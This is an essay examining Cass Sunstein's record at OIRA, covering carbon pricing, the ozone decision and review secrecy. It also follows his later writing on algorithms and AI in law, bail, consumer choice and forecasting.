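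The group published its figures in February 2010, in the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010). The central value was $21 a ton, with alternatives of $5, $35 and $65. Suppose an efficiency standard costs $300 million a year, brings $120 million in other benefits such as lower fuel bills, and prevents 10 million tons of emissions a year:

| Value per ton | Climate benefit | Net benefit of the rule |
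|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50 million | −$130 million |
| $21 | $210 million | $30 million |
| $35 | $350 million | $170 million |
| $65 | $650 million | $470 million |

The rule passes at $21 but fails badly at $5. Most of the difference between the three lower values comes from the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the weight of future harm. The $21 figure uses a rate of 3 percent, at which $100 of flood damage a century from now counts as about $5.20 today. The $5 figure uses 5 percent, which reduces the same damage to 76 cents. The $65 figure also uses 3 percent, but assumes that climate change turns out much worse than expected.

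The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon later raised its central value for emissions in 2010 from $21 to $32. That change alone raises the net benefit of the imaginary standard from $30 million to $140 million. An official price makes agencies consistent with one another, but it also gives whoever sets it a great deal of influence over climate policy.

### Adding up the benefits

Sunstein often cites the total net benefits of the rules he oversaw, but the published figures differ. His 2013 article gives more than $91 billion for the administration's first three years, a figure from OMB's draft 2012 report to Congress, and says this was more than 25 times the figure for the same period under George W. Bush. Harvard Magazine gives about $150 billion for Obama's whole first term, more than double what it says the Bush and Clinton administrations achieved in their first terms.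 The extra year may account for the higher total, but it can hardly explain the much smaller lead over Bush.

In an official letter of September 2011, Sunstein credited a single new air pollution rule with net benefits of more than $100 billion a year, more than the three-year total for all major rules. These numbers cannot all have come from the same method. They are also forecasts by the agencies that wrote the rules. OIRA generally used the agencies' figures in its annual report without recalculating them, reasoning that it and other offices had already checked them during review. The totals support Sunstein's claim that the expected benefits were large but are a poor basis for ranking presidents.

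### The ozone decision

In the same letter, Sunstein returned an EPA rule on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, which damages the lungs. This was the most controversial decision of his time at OIRA. The EPA had submitted the final rule in July 2011 to tighten the national limit that the Bush administration had set in 2008. Sunstein sent the letter to Lisa Jackson, the head of the EPA, on September 2 and wrote that Obama had told him to return the rule.

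Sunstein gave three reasons. The law did not require a new limit until the next regular review in 2013, so changing it sooner would create needless uncertainty. The draft relied on a review of the science as it stood in 2006, and a newer review was under way. The EPA was also already reducing ozone through other rules.

The Clean Air Act forbids the EPA to consider costs when it sets this limit, as Sunstein acknowledged in the letter. But he ended it by saying that the president wanted him to minimize regulatory costs, "particularly in this economically challenging time". The *New York Times* linked the decision to Obama's re-election campaign. Sunstein has called that report wrong and says Obama decided on the merits.

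It was reasonable to ask why the EPA should set a limit it would have to reconsider so soon. But the EPA did not finish the next review until October 2015, when it lowered the limit from 75 to 70 parts per billion, so the wait lasted four years rather than two. Sunstein also quoted numbers of lives saved for other EPA rules but gave no estimate of the illness and death that waiting would cause. This was a serious omission for someone who had spent decades telling governments to count the consequences on both sides.

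### Delay behind closed doors

The ozone letter was public, and it was the only formal return letter OIRA issued while Sunstein was there. Lisa Heinzerling, a Georgetown law professor who held senior posts at the EPA in 2009 and 2010, thought the cases without a public letter were worse. She wrote in *Who Will Run the EPA?* (2013) that OIRA kept rules it did not like without explaining why. OIRA had held an EPA list of "chemicals of concern" for almost three years, and a rule to protect workers from silica dust, which scars the lungs, for more than two.

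The 90-day limit did little to prevent this. According to Heinzerling, an agency often "requested" an extension only because someone at OMB had called and told it to. Clinton's order also required the White House to log who had elevated a dispute and required agencies to identify the changes made at OIRA's suggestion. Heinzerling says the administration followed almost none of these rules. When the first dispute over an EPA rule was elevated, she wrote a short memo for the public file, but OMB told her to keep it secret.

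Review times partly support her. In *A Pen, a Phone, and the U.S. Code*, Heinzerling reports that reviews averaged 50 days from 1994 to 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013. The worst delays therefore came after Sunstein left in August 2012, though some of the rules had been under review since his tenure.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation and has published Heinzerling's work, blamed industry for many of the changes. Its report *Behind Closed Doors at the White House* (2011) examined 1,080 meetings between OIRA and outsiders over ten years. Sixty-five percent of the participants represented industry, and 12 percent represented public interest groups. Rules discussed at a meeting were 29 percent more likely to change. OIRA changed 76 percent of rules under Obama, compared with 64 percent under Bush.

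This shows unequal access, but not that the meetings weakened the rules. Companies ask for meetings about expensive and disputed rules, which other agencies are also more likely to want to change. The count of changed rules does not show whether they became weaker or stronger. Sunstein says OIRA met with anyone who asked, and that he could not recall a meeting that produced entirely new information, though he attended few of them.

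His broader defense is that OIRA was an "information aggregator", needed to collect what other agencies knew because no single agency knows everything relevant to its rules. In his account, OIRA often passed on comments it did not agree with, and long delays usually meant that specialists elsewhere were still working on a hard problem. Legal Planet's *Confessions of a Regulatory Czar* (2013) found it remarkable that a champion of cost-benefit analysis would defend the office this way.

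Sunstein sounded more powerful in *Simpler*, his 2013 book about the job. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *Who Is Running OIRA?* (2013), Heinzerling quotes him as saying that he could "say no to members of the president's Cabinet" and that some rules "never saw the light of day". Sunstein also recalls a cabinet member joking, "I work for Cass Sunstein."

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Heinzerling suggests, because an office that collects everyone's objections and holds a rule until they are settled is powerful even when it has no objection of its own. Sunstein is probably right that many changes came from elsewhere in the government. But this strengthens Heinzerling's complaint about secrecy, because if a dozen offices can change or stall a rule, the public needs a record of which ones did. Sunstein explains well why the government needs such a review, but he does not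 explain why so much of it had to be secret.

### Back at Harvard, and later public posts

Sunstein returned to Harvard in August 2012 and by the following spring was Robert Walmsley University Professor, a title in the university's highest faculty rank. He founded the law school's Program on Behavioral Economics and Public Policy, which brought economists and psychologists together with lawyers. In counts published in 2014, he was the most cited American legal scholar by a wide margin, partly because he had written so much. By early 2015, Harvard Magazine credited him with 28 books of his own, 15 more with coauthors and around 500 scholarly articles.

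He also kept taking government appointments. In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much data the National Security Agency was collecting, Obama appointed Sunstein to a five-member group to review American surveillance. The group recommended that the government stop storing Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended the practice in 2015. According to his Harvard Law School biography, *Cass R. Sunstein*, he later served on the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on new technology.

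In 2018 he received the Holberg Prize, an award funded by the Norwegian government and sometimes described as a Nobel Prize for law and the humanities. In 2020 the World Health Organization made him chair of its advisory group on behavioral science.

Sunstein joined the Department of Homeland Security in February 2021, soon after Joe Biden became president, and served as senior counselor to its secretary. He worked on protecting people from floods and extreme heat, and on cutting the paperwork that he and Thaler call sludge. The department gave him its highest civilian honor in 2024.

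## From legal reasoning to algorithms and AI, 2001 to 2026

Sunstein first wrote about AI while still at Chicago, for a symposium published as *Legal Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Another contributor, Kevin Ashley, had built a program called HYPO for disputes over trade secrets. Given the facts of a new case, HYPO listed similar past cases, ranked them by how closely they matched and suggested arguments about the differences. It tended to cite the same cases as judges. Ashley saw this as a step toward a theory of legal argument, since lawyers argue largely by analogy with earlier decisions. In *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, Sunstein (2001) thought HYPO was closer to an "upscale LEXIS", a reference to the service lawyers use to search for cases.

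### The fired copilot

Sunstein's example was an airline that fires a copilot for refusing to fly a plane the copilot thinks is unsafe. In the state he imagines, employers can generally fire people for any reason, but courts have made exceptions for refusing to commit a crime, claiming workers' compensation or helping the police investigate the employer. Employers may still fire people for smoking at work, for political activity outside work, or for reporting a bank's possible regulatory violations.

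A program could match the copilot to an employee who refuses to commit perjury, since in both cases the employer's demand threatens other people. It could also match the copilot to the employee who reported the bank, since neither had been told to commit a crime. But counting similarities does not show which ones matter. Sunstein argued that a court needs a principle to decide that, and he offered two possible ones. Under the first, an employer may never fire someone for reasonably judging that a step is necessary to save lives. Under the second, an employer may always fire someone who refuses a reasonable, job-related order that involves no crime. Both principles fit all the earlier cases, but the copilot would win under the first and probably lose under the second.

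The court therefore has to decide which principle is better by asking whether protecting copilots would make flying safer or let them ground planes over trivial worries. Sunstein admitted that judges may not know, but he saw no sign that HYPO could make such a judgment. When asking whether computers could reason like lawyers, he answered "Not yet", leaving the possibility open because he had no argument that only human beings can evaluate legal principles. He thought later programs might propose competing principles and give reasons for preferring one.

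Eric Engle, who taught law at the University of Bremen, replied in *Smoke and Mirrors or Science?* (2002) that programs could already reason by analogy. In his example, a program compares a new case with three past cases that have three features each. The new case shares two features with the first and only one with each of the others, so the program applies the first case's rule. Sunstein had rejected this method because it treats every feature as equally important. Engle's better point was that neural networks, programs that adjust themselves as they process examples, could learn rules nobody had written for them. Today's language models are neural networks, so he was right about where progress would come from.

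Sunstein's claim no longer describes the technology. A leading AI model can now read the copilot's case, propose both principles and argue about their effects on safety. It is harder to establish whether it chooses well. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a Chicago law professor and Richard Posner's son, described some experiments. In a war crimes case, a sympathetic defendant slightly swayed human judges but not the AI models, which followed the law. In a dispute over which state's or country's law applied, the models made no mistakes, while the judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

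Posner thought such rigidity might be a weakness in a judge. But his experiments mostly tested whether models apply existing rules, and the copilot's case is difficult because existing rules don't settle it. Sunstein has become more open to machine judges. In Conversations with Tyler's *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), he called AI trials "very thinkable" but said "we're not there yet". He also noted that the Constitution guarantees criminal defendants a jury, and that juries apply moral views as well as deciding what happened.

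### Bail in New York

Sunstein came to trust algorithms for a different task, predicting what people will do. He often cites *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018). Judges in New York City had to decide whether to release defendants before trial, based on the risk that the defendants would not return to court. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) report in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the data covered arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, about 758,000 of which led to such a decision.

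Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on defendants' records and current charges. It combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Comparing it with the judges was difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. To get around this, the researchers relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants.

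Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm can choose which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. The researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved, so they can compare that group with the 80 the strict judge released. To estimate results for the whole city, they also had to make assumptions about the people whom even lenient judges jailed.

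In their simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, so the first figure is less dramatic than it sounds, though violent crime also fell in the simulation.

The judges did worst with the riskiest defendants. They released 48.5 percent of those the algorithm placed in the top 1 percent for risk, and 56.3 percent of the people released from this group failed to return to court. In *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein blames what he calls "Current Offense Bias": judges are too lenient when the current charge is minor, even if the defendant's record is bad, and too harsh when the charge is serious. He adds "Mugshot Bias", citing later research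 that found judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed in their photographs. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), he describes similar errors among doctors deciding whom to test for a heart attack.

Later work supports the finding that many judges predict badly. Rambachan and Ludwig reanalyzed the New York data and found that at least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges made systematic errors, even allowing for judges who had private information or who cared more about some mistakes than others. New York changed its bail law in 2019, so the figures may not describe its courts today. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90 percent of the judges they studied were less accurate than an algorithm when they overrode its advice, while 10 percent were more accurate.

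The evidence that algorithms improve real courts is much weaker. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a risk score and a recommendation in about half of 1,891 hearings. Seeing the recommendation reduced the judge's rate of disagreement with it from about 30 percent to about 25 percent, but did not significantly reduce mistakes. Always following the recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, because the algorithm recommended cash bail too often. A language model of the time also did worse than the judge.

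The Wisconsin score was a simple tally of nine factors, so the trial does not show that a better algorithm would fail. Advice can also influence judges. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research in *Man and Machine* and concluded that such tools had so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Sunstein told an audience at Harvard Law School in November 2025 that if courts used algorithms instead of people, "crime goes way down". That result comes from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case, so it is a poor forecast of what happens when judges can ignore its advice.

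### Why removing noise can leave bias

*Noise* (2021), which Sunstein wrote with Daniel Kahneman and the business professor Olivier Sibony, gave this work a general theory. The book distinguishes bias, which is systematic error in one direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. Sunstein had already found noise in his experiments on punitive damages. In one example from the book, an insurance company asked its underwriters to price the same risks independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the typical difference was 55 percent.

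The book measures overall error by squaring the mistakes, which gives a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a defendant's true risk of missing court is 30 percent. Half the judges estimate 10 percent and half estimate 50 percent. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their noise is 20 points and their squared error is 400. An algorithm that always outputs 40 percent has a bias of 10 points, no noise and a squared error of 100, so it is more accurate. If it always output 60 percent, its squared error would be 900, and the judges would be more accurate despite their disagreements.

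A fixed algorithm removes noise because it always gives the same answer for the same facts, but that answer can still be wrong. If the algorithm overstates the risk of one group of people, it does so in every case, and members of that group have no chance of being assigned a more lenient judge.

In *Governing by Algorithm?*, Sunstein (2022) recognized a serious form of this objection. An algorithm can pick up discrimination from its inputs or from what it predicts. For example, if police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, an algorithm that predicts arrests will exaggerate how much crime Black defendants commit. Removing race from the data does not solve the problem, because the arrests are still unequal.

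Sunstein answered that a properly built algorithm can still reduce discrimination. He had argued this more fully in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, three of the bail study's authors. An employer who turns down a woman because of her sex can invent another reason, and may not even know that her sex influenced the decision. With an algorithm, investigators can check what data its builders used and what they told it to predict. They can then change the sex entered for an applicant and see whether the result changes. Sunstein and his coauthors thought the law should require companies to keep the records needed for these checks.

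An audit may still leave a hard choice between two ideas of fairness. Suppose people labeled high risk reoffend 60 percent of the time and people labeled low risk reoffend 20 percent of the time, whichever of two groups they belong to. The labels then mean the same thing for everyone. But suppose half of Group A gets the high-risk label and only a quarter of Group B does:

| Per 100 people | Group A | Group B |
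|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 70 |
| Would not reoffend but labeled high risk | 20 | 10 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labeled | 33% | 14% |

A harmless member of Group A is more than twice as likely to get the wrong label. When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect algorithm can give the labels the same meaning for each group and also give each group the same error rates. Sunstein and his coauthors are right that an algorithm makes this choice visible, while it would stay hidden in a judge's intuition. But seeing the choice requires access to the algorithm, and the company behind COMPAS, a well-known risk score in American courts, publishes little about how it works.

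In *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (2023), Mills largely accepts Sunstein's theory but warns that technical and practical problems can undo the benefits. Sunstein does not want governments to use algorithms everywhere. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he suggests judging each use by its costs and benefits, the test he had applied to regulations at OIRA.

### The coronavirus and the worst case

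Sunstein's earlier work on fear led him into a conspicuous mistake. In a Bloomberg column on February 28, 2020, he wrote that many people were more afraid of the coronavirus than they had reason to be, and blamed probability neglect. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how large the threat was, which should have made him more careful about calling the fear excessive. An individual's risk in the United States was low that day, but 100 cases doubling every three days would become more than 100,000 in a month. By late March he was arguing that the costs and benefits favored strict measures.

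*Averting Catastrophe* (2021) discusses what to do when nobody can say how likely a disaster is, a problem the column had left out. One rule, called maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks this is usually a poor rule when the probabilities are known, since anyone who followed it strictly would hardly ever cross a street. He considers it reasonable when people cannot estimate the probabilities, the worst case is catastrophic, preventing it does not cost too much, and the precaution does not create a catastrophic risk of its own. These conditions develop the narrow rule of precaution he had proposed in *Laws of Fear*.

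In a 2023 article, *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, Sunstein wrote that AI may involve uncertainty in the sense used by the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk, where the probabilities are known. He did not conclude that governments should always remove the worst case, because doing so might also remove the chance of enormous benefits, which he called "miracles". This leaves a lot to judgment, since people who disagree about AI often disagree about how much would be lost by being cautious.

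### AI as adviser and as seller

Sunstein returns to choice architecture in his work on AI and consumers. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he discusses "choice engines", AI systems that help people choose products. Suppose one car costs $28,000 and uses $2,000 of fuel a year, and another costs $31,000 and uses $1,200. A buyer who looks only at the sticker price will take the first. A choice engine could point out that over eight years, with fuel, the first costs $44,000 and the second $40,600. It could also consider how far the buyer drives and whether she cares about safety or speed.

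This improves on a single default for everyone, which suits some people badly. Sunstein would leave buyers free to reject the advice, for the same reasons he gave in *Nudge*. He also warned that whoever runs the choice engine may be ignorant or self-interested, and that an AI system may itself be biased. An operator paid by a carmaker could use the engine to steer the same buyer toward the more profitable car.

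*Algorithmic Harm* (2025), written with Oren Bar-Gill, a Harvard law professor, is about sellers who use algorithms to tailor prices and products to each customer. Bar-Gill and Sunstein argue that whether this helps or harms customers depends on how well they understand what they are buying. Suppose a store sells a vitamin pill for $20. A customer who understands the pill well would pay only $15, so a personal price of $14 lets her buy it and gain $1. Another customer wrongly thinks the pill will cure his back pain and would pay $60, though it is worth only $10 to him. At the ordinary price he loses $10. If an algorithm detects his mistake and the store charges him $55, he loses $45.

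Bar-Gill and Sunstein therefore want better information for consumers, more openness about how companies' algorithms work, and in some cases direct regulation of them. Distinguishing customers who gain from those who lose gives a clearer reason to regulate than a general dislike of personalized prices. But rules based on this distinction are harder to enforce, because a regulator has to tell an informed preference from a mistake. Sunstein also favors a new legal right not to be manipulated, starting with clear cases such as hidden terms that commit people to monthly payments.

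### Predicting hits and revolutions

In *Imperfect Oracle*, Sunstein (2025) brings together his case for algorithms and his doubts about them. He wrote it as part of an Accelerator Fellowship in AI ethics at the University of Oxford. The book's optimistic half extends the argument of *Noise* to AI in general. This goes a little too far, because a bail algorithm returns the same score for the same facts, while a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, especially if the user rewords it.

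In the other half, Sunstein argues that some things are unpredictable for AI and people alike. One of his main pieces of evidence is the Music Lab experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts, in which about 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors chose without knowing what others had downloaded. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds", each showing how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

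The same song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another, depending largely on what the first few visitors liked. The songs that did best among the independent listeners rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but most others could rank almost anywhere. In a second version, the site listed songs in order of popularity, and the results became even less predictable. Songs at the top of the list had an advantage, like the dishes placed first in Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria.

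This is strong evidence for one part of Sunstein's claim. A forecaster who knows only the songs has to make the same forecast for all eight worlds. Since the worlds had different winners, the forecast must be wrong in some of them, however intelligent the forecaster is. But the experiment does not show that hits are unpredictable once people have started listening. Sunstein accepts that algorithms can do better if they keep getting new data, and streaming services have plenty of it. Real musicians also have reputations and marketing budgets, which the experiment deliberately left out.

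Sunstein's account of revolutions relies on Timur Kuran, his coauthor on availability cascades. Kuran argued that people living under a repressive government hide their real opinions, and that nobody can see how many others would have to protest before a given person joined. Suppose ten people would join after seeing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 others protest. The first person starts, the second follows, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person instead needs to see two others, the first protests alone. An observer who knew almost everything about these ten people could still get the outcome completely wrong.

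AI has nevertheless become good at estimating how likely political events are. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that asks people and AI models about future events. It uses an error score on which 0 is perfect and answering "50 percent" every time gives 0.25. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and 0.101 for the best model it had tested. If the trend continued, the institute expected AI to catch up around the end of 2026.

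These results are evidence against the broad claim that AI will be bad at predicting politics, which is one way to read *Imperfect Oracle*. They are weaker evidence against Sunstein's actual argument, because a good average over many questions does not show that a model can foresee a rare uprising. He also accepts that algorithms may learn something about hidden opinions from what people search for online. An AI system might therefore warn that a government is fragile long before anyone could predict the week it will fall, and even that warning would be useful to a foreign ministry or a dissident.
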